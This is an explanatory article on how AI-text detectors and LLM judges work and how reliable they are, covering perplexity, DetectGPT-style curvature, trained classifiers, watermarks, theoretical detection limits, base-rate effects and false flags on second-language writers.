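# Detecting AI-generated text and the reliability of AI judgements of tone and quality

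## What is being judged, by which tools, and how errors are counted

AI-text detection is the attempt to determine, from the text alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. People have used software for this since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use, and they now also use it to judge a text's tone and quality. Teachers, editors and recruiters act on the results. How far they can rely on them depends on the question, the tool, and how its testers counted errors.

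Suppose an admissions officer finds this paragraph in an application:

> The library closed at nine, but the caretaker let me stay until he had finished the floors. I learned most of my chemistry in that extra hour, to the sound of a mop bucket.

Someone might paste a text into a chatbot and ask whether an AI wrote it, whether it sounds sincere, and whether it is good writing. The chatbot may answer all three questions in the same confident tone, although each calls for a different kind of correct answer.

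### Three questions and their kinds of truth

Who wrote a text is a fact about its history, even if nobody can recover it from the wording. But a person and an AI may both have contributed. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, note that a model may generate a whole text, rephrase a draft by someone writing in a second language, or merely correct the grammar, and they ask at which stage its involvement should be flagged. An institution has to decide this before "did an AI write this?" has a yes-or-no answer for mixed text. Once it has, the document's history determines the answer, and researchers can build a test with known answers. For their test, Jabarian and Imas took human passages from before 2020 and had four language models write counterparts.

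Tone depends on how readers take a text, so the closest thing to a right answer about whether a paragraph sounds sincere is what a suitable group of readers reports. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) used combined human ratings as their answer key. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment (how positive or negative it is), and fifteen rated each sentence in another set for toxicity, all on a seven-point scale. Agreement among the raters was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Readers would presumably disagree about sincerity at least as much as they did about toxicity.

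Quality is even harder to judge, because the verdict depends on the reader. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to the output of prompted models 82.7% of the time, while lay readers showed no clear preference, choosing the human text 44.0% of the time. After the researchers trained the models further on books, both groups favoured the AI text, experts 62.2% of the time and lay readers 68.9%. The experts often gave similar reasons, citing the narrator's perspective and precise observation of character, while lay readers spoke more generally of a text as moving or beautiful.

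Readers within a group can also disagree. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers who chose between stories by leading models agreed barely more often than chance (0.070 on the same kind of coefficient). Their comments suggest that they noticed the same features but ranked them differently, some putting narrative clarity first and others emotional immediacy. The stories were close in quality, which leaves more room for taste than comparing a good story with a poor one. Agreement may be higher on narrower questions. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that language models struggle to convey to each other in words, such as "comic voice", and found that people agreed moderately or highly on 76% of them.

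A dispute from October 2026 illustrates the difference between authorship and quality. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) recounts Vauhini Vara's allegation that a language model had generated the story that won that year's Caine Prize for African writing. The story's author has responded publicly. The prize was awarded for the story's merit, so it is not evidence of who wrote it, and proof that a person or a model wrote the story would not change the quality of its sentences.

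### The detector and the LLM judge

A detector is a program built only to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai are commercial examples. A detector gives each text a score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be AI-written. Some detectors use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. Others learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

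An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that someone asks to rate, compare or classify a text. It will answer all three of the admissions officer's questions. Developers use such judges heavily to rank the answers of other models, and much of the evidence on their reliability comes from that work rather than from judging essays and application letters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat the judge as a measuring instrument. Replacing the judge can change the score of an unchanged text, and the new score alone does not show whether the new judge is more accurate or just biased in a different direction. A chatbot's opinion of an essay is therefore a measurement by one model version under one set of instructions.

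A chatbot normally has no record of its past outputs, so it cannot look up what it wrote for other users. It composes its reply from the current conversation and from patterns it absorbed in training. Even when asked whether it wrote a text itself, it therefore judges from the text alone, much as a stranger might. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may make up answers to such questions and that these answers are "not reliable evidence of authorship".

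In a few cases, a model can check where a text came from. The text may appear earlier in the same conversation, or a web search may find a published copy. Some companies also embed a hidden signal, called a watermark, in their models' output. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes how its Gemini app looks for one, though the title does not mention text. Whether a model can recognize its own style without any record, an ability called self-recognition, has to be tested by experiment.

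### Error rates and the threshold

A detector gives a text a score and calls it AI-written if the score is at or above a threshold that someone has chosen. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the tool wrongly flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag. Jabarian and Imas write s for the score and τ for the threshold, so the false-positive rate is the probability that s ≥ τ given a human author, and the false-negative rate is the probability that s < τ given an AI author.

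In an invented example, five texts by people score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and five by an AI score 0.30, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | False-positive rate | AI texts missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Because the two sets of scores overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but lets more AI text through. Where to set it depends on which mistake is worse, and Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions make this choice openly. Under their proposal, an institution first chooses the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, then sets each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compares how much AI text each still catches. They also report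 a measure that needs no threshold, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. In the invented example, the AI text scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, or 88%.

A single "accuracy" figure blends the two error rates and describes a collection of texts. Emily wrote about the Caine Prize dispute because she wondered what such a figure means for one particular text. The admissions officer wants to know how likely a flagged paragraph is to be AI-written, which depends on both the error rates and the base rate, the share of texts in her pile that are AI-written.

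Ratings on a scale need other measures. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use bias and mean absolute error. Bias is the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores, counting differences in opposite directions as positive and negative. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, regardless of direction. A judge that rates one sentence two points too high and the next two points too low has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of two.

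### Agreement beyond chance

When no answer key exists, researchers ask how far raters agree, and the plain percentage can flatter them. Suppose two editors sort 100 paragraphs into "good" and "not good", with these results:

| | Editor B: good | Editor B: not good |
|---|---|---|
| Editor A: good | 75 | 10 |
| Editor A: not good | 10 | 5 |

Two editors agree on 80 paragraphs out of 100, but each calls 85% of the paragraphs good. If they had assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on "good" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and on "not good" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), or 74.5% in all. An agreement coefficient measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. The most common, Cohen's kappa, is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Here it is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.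 If both editors had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters and to ordered scales.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human verdicts. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers, they found that raw agreement of about 85% corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement on two equally used labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw percentage excludes pairs that the human raters called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

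A low agreement coefficient can also mislead. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked whether each required step appeared in a model's analysis of human-rights cases. They gave the same answer 97% of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.14. Nearly every step was present, so students who guessed at random but marked steps present at the same rate would have agreed almost as often. The low kappa therefore doesn't show that the students were careless, as they had only 11 disagreements in 240 items. Kappa can be interpreted only alongside the raw percentage agreement and the distribution of labels.

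### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict on the same text when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if its verdict measures what it is supposed to measure. A valid verdict on authorship matches the text's known origin, and a valid verdict on tone matches readers' judgements of it. Quality has no neutral answer key, so validity there can only mean matching the judgements of a named group of readers.

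An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine judges were dependable by the usual standard after a single scoring, and one returned identical scores every time when the randomness in its output was switched off. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below the human scores and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 above, and removing the randomness changed no tested judge's average by more than nine points. The human scores came from online correction platforms that document little about their raters, so they are not a reliable standard for measuring any one judge's error. But the two models' averages differ by 219 points on the same essays regardless of the human scores, so at least one must be wrong. Asking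 a judge again and averaging its answers only "sharpens a biased number", as Sunkavalli puts it, because averaging reduces random variation but leaves the bias in place.

The opposite failure occurs when the average score stays steady but individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then reran the same comparison. The overall score, out of 100, was 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 in three runs, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between one run and another. Of the 105 that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the total. Close calls were the least stable, with 43.4% of exact ties changing on a rerun, compared with about 5% of the clearest verdicts.

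Yorke's figures show that the average was stable, but not that it was correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who did have human ratings for comparison, found the same gap between the average and individual texts. On a seven-point scale, their sentiment judges had an average bias of only 0.07 points but were off by 0.37 points on a typical sentence, which is still a small error. The error on individual texts is the relevant one for someone assessing a single paragraph.

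Agreement among several judges does not establish validity either. In the study by Raina and colleagues, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the law students did about how thorough the legal reasoning was (0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The students' disagreement must explain part of this weak correlation, since no judge could closely track an average of ratings that barely agree.

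A reliability statistic cannot replace an answer key. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for error-free marks. In simulation, changing only how much the answers differed in completeness moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed the same. The coefficient therefore mostly describes the answers. Zhu argues that researchers need either known right answers or several wordings of the instructions to learn about the judge.

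### Five kinds of study

Theoretical work on detectors concerns how well any detector could perform, given how much human and AI writing overlap. Tests on texts of known origin, such as Jabarian and Imas's, measure how often a particular tool misattributes a particular kind of text. Jabarian and Imas expect their results to become outdated as models and detectors change. For tone and quality, researchers compare an AI judge's ratings with those of human raters to measure how closely the judge matches those particular raters.

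Other experiments keep the text fixed and change only what surrounds it, such as the wording of the request or the author label (a true or false statement of who wrote the text). They show whether a verdict depends on something other than the text. They need no answer key, but without one they cannot establish which of two conflicting verdicts was right. Studies of real use show what people do with the tools and what happens when they act on a score, though the true author usually remains unknown.

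## How detectors score a text and what theory says about their limits

A detector can measure a text's perplexity, learn from labelled examples, check whether small changes would make the text less predictable, or look for a watermark left by the generator. Each method tends to mistake a different kind of human writing for AI text. The same mathematical limit applies to all of them, and it depends on how much human and AI writing overlap.

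### Perplexity and its variation

A language model works through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. A detector can run a model over a finished text and read off the probability of each word that actually appears. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ]

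where pᵢ is the probability of word i given all the words before it. Multiplying the probabilities, taking the Nth root and dividing 1 by the result gives the same answer.

Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, uses the sentence "For lunch today, I ate a bowl of soup" and then replaces "soup" with "spiders". With invented probabilities for the last four words, the calculation runs as follows:

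| Ending | "a" | "bowl" | "of" | Last word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/256 | 4 |
| spiders | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2048 | 1/65,536 | 16 |

A perplexity of 4 means the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from four equally likely options. One odd word raised it to 16.

Many detectors also use burstiness, the variation in perplexity across a document. Suppose the sentences of one text have perplexities of 10, 11, 9 and 10, and those of another have 4, 22, 6 and 8. Both average 10, but the standard deviation is 0.7 in the first text and 7.1 in the second. A burstiness detector would treat the first text, which is more even, as more likely to be AI-written. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on both perplexity and burstiness.

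Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found in *Detecting the Machine* that AI answers had systematically lower perplexity than human ones. A detector based on this difference reached an AUROC of about 0.91, meaning that it gave the AI text the more AI-like score in about 91% of random pairs of one AI and one human text. AUROC is the usual name for the threshold-free measure that Jabarian and Imas report. The AI answers in *Detecting the Machine* came mainly from ChatGPT and Mistral 7B, which are now old models.

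No single perplexity threshold suits every text. *AI vs. Human* (2023), a study of early ChatGPT output, set the threshold at 2.6 for scientific abstracts and 4.6 for encyclopedia-style descriptions. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it, so a score from one tool means little in another.

Human-written text can also have low perplexity. Famous texts appear many times in a model's training data, so the model learns to predict them well. This is why, as Emi explains, perplexity detectors flag the Declaration of Independence and may also flag Wikipedia articles. Emi works for Pangram, which sells a rival kind of detector, but the mechanism follows from how language models are trained.

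People writing in a second language are also at risk of being wrongly flagged, because they tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes a test of seven detectors from 2023 on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The essays that all seven wrongly flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6% (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). Simplifying the vocabulary of essays by American eighth-graders raised the number of false flags. Together, these results are good evidence that word choice caused many of the errors, at least in those detectors.

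Some professions require predictable prose. European patent law, for example, requires claims to be clear and concise. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that this pushes human drafting towards the same low perplexity and low burstiness as AI text.

### Curvature and comparisons between models

A text can have low perplexity because an AI wrote it or because its subject makes the wording easy to predict. Curvature methods try to separate these cases by comparing the text's probability with that of close variants. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that a model's own output sits near a local peak of probability, so almost any small rewrite of it is less probable. A person's sentence is usually not at a peak, so a rewrite may be more or less probable.

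DetectGPT first blanks out random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, and a second model fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times. The model suspected of writing the text then gives a log-probability to the original and to every rewrite. The score is

(log-probability of the original − average log-probability of the rewrites) / standard deviation of the rewrites

Suppose an AI text has a log-probability of −120 and its rewrites average −130, with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is 2. A human text at −150 whose rewrites average −151, with the same standard deviation, scores 0.2. On fake news articles written by one open model, Mitchell and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type.

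The method needs the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and companies often don't release them. A detector can use another model's probabilities instead, but it then performs worse. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for DetectGPT on text from five open models, but 0.72 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Bao and colleagues replaced the rewrites with something cheaper. Their method leaves the text as it is and, at each position, compares the chosen word with other words that the model could have put there. After the word "President", to take an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model might give "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The method draws thousands of alternatives from such lists and computes

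curvature = (log-probability of the actual words − average for the drawn words) / standard deviation of the drawn words

In an invented example, a text has nine positions, and at each one a single word has a probability of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −1, −2 and −2, so a word drawn according to them averages −1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over nine positions, the total averages −13.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A text that uses the likeliest word every time totals −9, which is 3 standard deviations above the average, so its curvature is 3. A text that uses the likeliest word about half the time has a curvature near 0. These happen to be the typical values that Bao and colleagues report for machine and human text, respectively.

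The method runs the model once per text, so it took four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text, using one stand-in model to draw the alternatives and another to score them. *Glimpse* estimates the missing probabilities of commercial models so that those models can do the scoring themselves.

Binoculars scores a text using two similar language models. It measures how improbable the text's words are under one model, then divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are under the same model. An unusual subject makes the next word harder to predict for both models, so it raises both numbers and its effect on the ratio largely cancels out. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the text.

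These comparisons should wrongly flag simple writing less often than raw perplexity does, because the alternatives to a simple sentence are usually simple too. They don't prevent the same error on memorized writing, because a famous sentence is far more probable than any variant of it and so scores like AI text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) lists DetectGPT among the methods that fail on the Declaration of Independence. Set phrases in contracts and technical documents probably carry a smaller risk of the same error.

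### Classifiers trained on matched pairs

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features separate human text from AI text. If the human examples were mostly diaries and the AI examples mostly recipes, it would learn to tell diaries from recipes. Pangram therefore pairs each human text with an AI-generated text of the same length, tone and topic.

Emi and Spero, both of Pangram, describe a training loop that starts with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. They trained a first classifier on some of these documents and their AI doubles, then ran it on a large pool of other human texts. They added the texts it wrongly flagged as AI to the training set, along with AI doubles of those texts, and trained again. They search for hard examples in this way, a method called hard negative mining, because most examples are so easy that adding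 more at random barely improves the classifier.

A classifier that processes the raw text can pick up specific word habits that general measures of style miss. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. The study's 14 general measures of style missed these differences, but EditLens, a trained detector, could use them. EditLens classifies text scoring below 0.16 as human, above 0.63 as AI-generated, and anything between as AI-edited.

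Classifiers are most likely to mistake human writing for AI text when it is of a kind they were not trained on. Emi and Spero tested this by leaving all email out of Pangram's training data and then running it on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. It flagged 0.8% of them as AI-generated. After they trained it on most of that collection, it made no errors on 1,000 held-out emails. Baidya and colleagues found the same weakness in five other trained classifiers, which were nearly perfect on texts like their training data (AUROC of at least 0.994) but did worse on a different collection.

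Training a detector on the kind of text it will judge can also remove a bias. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who trained detectors on essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. So the false flags on TOEFL essays were a fault of particular detectors, and better training data can fix it. However, the fix only works for writing that resembles the training data, and a collection that ends in 2021 has no essays by people who had picked up phrases from chatbots.

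ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than people's answers to the same question. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) warns that a classifier trained without correcting for this difference tends to flag long human texts as AI-generated. To control for this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length.

### Watermarks

A watermark must be added while the model is generating the text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular scheme. Before each new token, a pseudo-random rule based on the previous token splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model then favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but a program that knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

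If the lists are equally long, a 200-token text by someone who doesn't know the rule should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 150 would be seven standard deviations too high, which almost never happens by chance. In a test on news articles, the scheme caught 99.8% of watermarked text with 1% false positives.

Only whoever runs a model can watermark its output by biasing its choice of words, so the method depends on their cooperation. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that all the major providers would have to take part, since anyone who wanted to avoid detection could switch to a model without a watermark. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, the detection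 rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

The green list is unrelated to style, so a language learner or a patent lawyer is at no special risk of being flagged. People who paste in or quote watermarked text can be flagged, and a very repetitive text might be flagged by accident because a repeated phrase brings the same green tokens each time. Sadasivan and colleagues also worked out a model's lists by querying it many times, and a person with those lists could forge text that the detector would flag as the model's.

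A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search it for a match, though storing users' conversations raises privacy concerns. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how such a system could incriminate an innocent student. A malicious teacher asks the model to paraphrase the student's essay, the provider stores the paraphrase, and a later search for the essay turns up the paraphrase as a close match.

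### The limit set by overlap

Whatever its method, a detector has to work with the differences that exist between human and AI text. Schnell pictures two lotteries over all possible texts, one for human writers and one for an AI, each giving every text x some probability. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the lotteries are:

TV = ½ × the sum over all texts of |P_human(x) − P_AI(x)|

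The total variation distance (TV) between the probability distributions of human and AI text is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, even a detector that uses the exact distributions would be wrong at least ½ × (1 − TV) of the time.

Sadasivan and colleagues used this to derive an upper limit on a detector's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the share of random AI-human pairs that the detector ranks correctly, counting ties as half, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

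TV is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two lotteries can give to any one set of texts. The texts above a threshold form such a set. The share of AI texts caught can therefore never exceed the false-positive rate by more than TV. This keeps the whole curve below a line, and the area under that line gives the result:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.5 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875, and for TV = 0.2 it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

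A simple example shows where the 0.875 comes from. Suppose half of what people write could only come from a person, half of what the AI writes could only come from the AI, and the rest is stock phrases that both produce equally often. In a random pair of one human text and one AI text, at least one is distinctive three times out of four, and a perfect detector ranks the pair correctly. In the remaining quarter of cases both are stock phrases, so the detector can only guess and is right half the time, which gives 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

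An institution that worries about false accusations faces a tighter limit than AUROC suggests. If it tolerates only 1% false positives, it can catch at most 1% plus TV of the AI texts:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The inequality is mathematically sound. Sadasivan and colleagues also forecast that better language models will imitate people more closely and so shrink TV, but this forecast is disputed. There are far too many possible texts to measure TV for real ones, so the researchers used substitutes. In one experiment, they trained small networks on an artificial language with known probabilities. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with human web text after reducing the vocabulary to five groups of tokens. In both experiments,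 the larger models came closer to the original.

Mitchell and colleagues doubted that TV falls reliably with model size, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models they tried. They also noted that developers now train models with human feedback, which rewards other things besides imitation. GPT-2 had no such training, and a chatbot trained to be clear and helpful may drift away from ordinary human prose as it improves. Evidence from 2026 favours this objection, although it also shows that users can deliberately make AI text harder to detect. Epoch AI found that three commercial detectors caught nearly everything that leading models wrote from a plain prompt, but missed noticeably more when the models imitated a particular author.

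Watermarks fit the same mathematics. They make the AI's lottery less like the human one, which raises TV and lifts the ceiling.

### What more text can and cannot do

The total variation (TV) distance in the formula applies to a single text of a given length. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text. An investigator checking whether a bot runs a social media account can collect hundreds of posts. Small differences add up, so the TV distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, unless the human and machine distributions are identical.

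Suppose that in the stock-phrase example, TV for a single text is only 0.2, so 80% of each side's texts are stock. The chance that ten independent texts are all stock is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. TV for the set of ten is therefore 0.89, and the ceiling on AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.994. This example favors the detector because one distinctive text is enough to identify the source. Detection takes far more samples if people and the AI use the same phrases at slightly different rates. The number of samples Chakraborty and colleagues give grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

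In tests of this idea, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it had two independent passages instead of one. Several other detectors also did better with longer passages. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detectors still did better on longer passages than on short ones.

The two papers are compatible. The first is about what happens to detection as the distributions of human and AI text move closer together, and the second is about how much extra evidence can help while they still differ. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls the first result pessimistic because it leaves out the length and number of samples.

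Whether a detector can reliably classify a single short text remains an open question. The admissions officer has only 34 words and no other samples from the same source. She could add the applicant's other writing, but if an AI wrote only some of it, those pieces tell her little about the rest, and mixing them breaks the assumption that everything came from one source. Even a longer essay would not give her independent samples, because its sentences share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence increases the amount of text needed. Schnell adds that more text never makes an ideal detector less accurate, but that this alone does not guarantee that the error shrinks to zero.

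There is also no single human lottery. A child in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language would each have a different one, as Schnell observes, and every model and prompt has its own too. A detector may easily separate most pairs of human and model lotteries but fail on a few. The officer cannot work out from theory which pair she is dealing with. Only tests on similar texts can help with that, or evidence from outside the text, which a detector doesn't have. For instance, she can ask the applicant about the caretaker.

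### From error rates to a flagged essay

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. What a flag means depends on how many of the essays were AI-written to begin with:

| | 10% AI-written | 1% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
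| False flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When AI use is rare, more than half of the flagged students are innocent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem, where b is the base rate, c the share of AI texts caught and f the false-positive rate:

probability that a flagged text is AI-written = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

When few texts are AI-written, even a low false-positive rate can make most of a detector's flags wrong. In Schnell's example, 1% of essays are AI-written, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the human-written ones. Only 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written.

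The same arithmetic applies to a score of "98% AI". Schnell lists several things the number might mean, such as an estimate of how much of the text looks AI-written or a rank within some reference collection. Even if the developers intended it as a probability, they had to assume a base rate, which may be quite different from the rate in a particular classroom.

The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of essays a student submits. If a student writes five essays without AI and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Over 40 essays, it rises to about 33%.

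A detector's errors on the same person's writing are probably not independent, since a detector that wrongly flags one essay because of the writer's style may well flag the next. In the extreme case, the same 10 students out of 1,000 would be wrongly flagged on all five essays, and nobody else would be. Fewer people would be accused than if errors were independent, but the evidence against each would look overwhelming. A second flag on the same person's writing is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

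### What zero errors can show

Epoch AI ran 495 human-written passages through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither detector flagged any of them. Their false-positive rates could still be above zero. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction r of human texts, the chance that it flags none of 495 independent texts is (1 − r)⁴⁹⁵, which is about 5% when r = 0.6%.

Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit at the rate where that chance drops to 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of texts approximates this limit, and 3/495 is about 0.6%. The true rate may be far lower, but this test alone cannot establish that. At 0.6%, the university with 1% AI-written essays would still have about 59 false flags alongside its 90 correct ones.

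Even that limit is somewhat optimistic. The test used five passages from each of only 99 authors, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the passages are not fully independent. If a detector's errors depended entirely on the author, the test would have only 99 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 3%. The authors were also established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so the limit does not apply to students or to people writing in a language they are still learning.

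## Detectors tested on texts whose origin is known

To test detectors on texts of known origin, researchers usually collect human writing from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generate AI writing themselves by prompting models. The false-positive rates they find range from zero to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences between detectors.

### The 2023 results and writers of English as a second language

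Detectors got their reputation for unreliability in 2023. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools that year and judged them neither accurate nor reliable, and in July OpenAI withdrew its own classifier, citing its low accuracy. The test of seven detectors that Liang describes also led to criticism that they were unfair. On average, they wrongly flagged 61.3% of 91 TOEFL essays, all by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, according to Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) in *Different Time, Different Language*. The seven detectors unanimously flagged about a fifth of the TOEFL essays. One detector flagged nearly 98% of them, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

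Jabarian and Imas consider the 14-tool study out of date because it tested tools built on older techniques. The seven-detector test is also dated. Its two groups of students differed in age, country and assignment as well as first language, so language may not account for the whole gap.

Al Ali and colleagues ran the same essays through the 2025 version of Plagramme, a commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. This is a large improvement on the seven older detectors, the best of which flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were (a correlation between 0 and 0.04), so low perplexity, the usual explanation, does not account for the false flags. Their cause is unknown.

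The same detector showed no such gap in Czech, flagging 2 of 100 essays by learners and 1 of 100 by native-speaking schoolchildren. The learners' Czech was harder to predict than the native speakers'. Grammatical errors make a text less predictable, which can outweigh the effect of a small vocabulary. Czech has complicated word endings, which give learners more chances to make such errors. A bias against people writing in English as a second language may therefore not extend to second-language writers of other languages.

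Comparing a document with an edited version of itself avoids the problem of mismatched groups. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, did this with 135,389 manuscripts, mostly academic, by non-native authors. Native-speaking editors had corrected each one at Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. They ran 13 freely available detectors at their default settings. These are six of the results for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022:

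| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | word predictability | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | curvature | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing more than halved MAGE's false positives and raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter, even though the author and the argument stayed the same. These two detectors were evidently responding to style. The study provides weaker evidence about fairness because it has no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. It also has no AI text, so the near-perfect figure for Binoculars does not show that it can detect AI text. Log-rank flagged every text, but it might still separate human from AI writing with a different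 threshold.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors on essays by English-language learners and by other students. All four had lower recall on the learners' essays, by 2 to 8 percentage points (0.77 against 0.85 for Desklib, the best of the four). Basu and colleagues, who work for Grammarly's parent company, treat low recall as a sign of false flags, but they do not define recall clearly enough to convert it into a false-positive rate.

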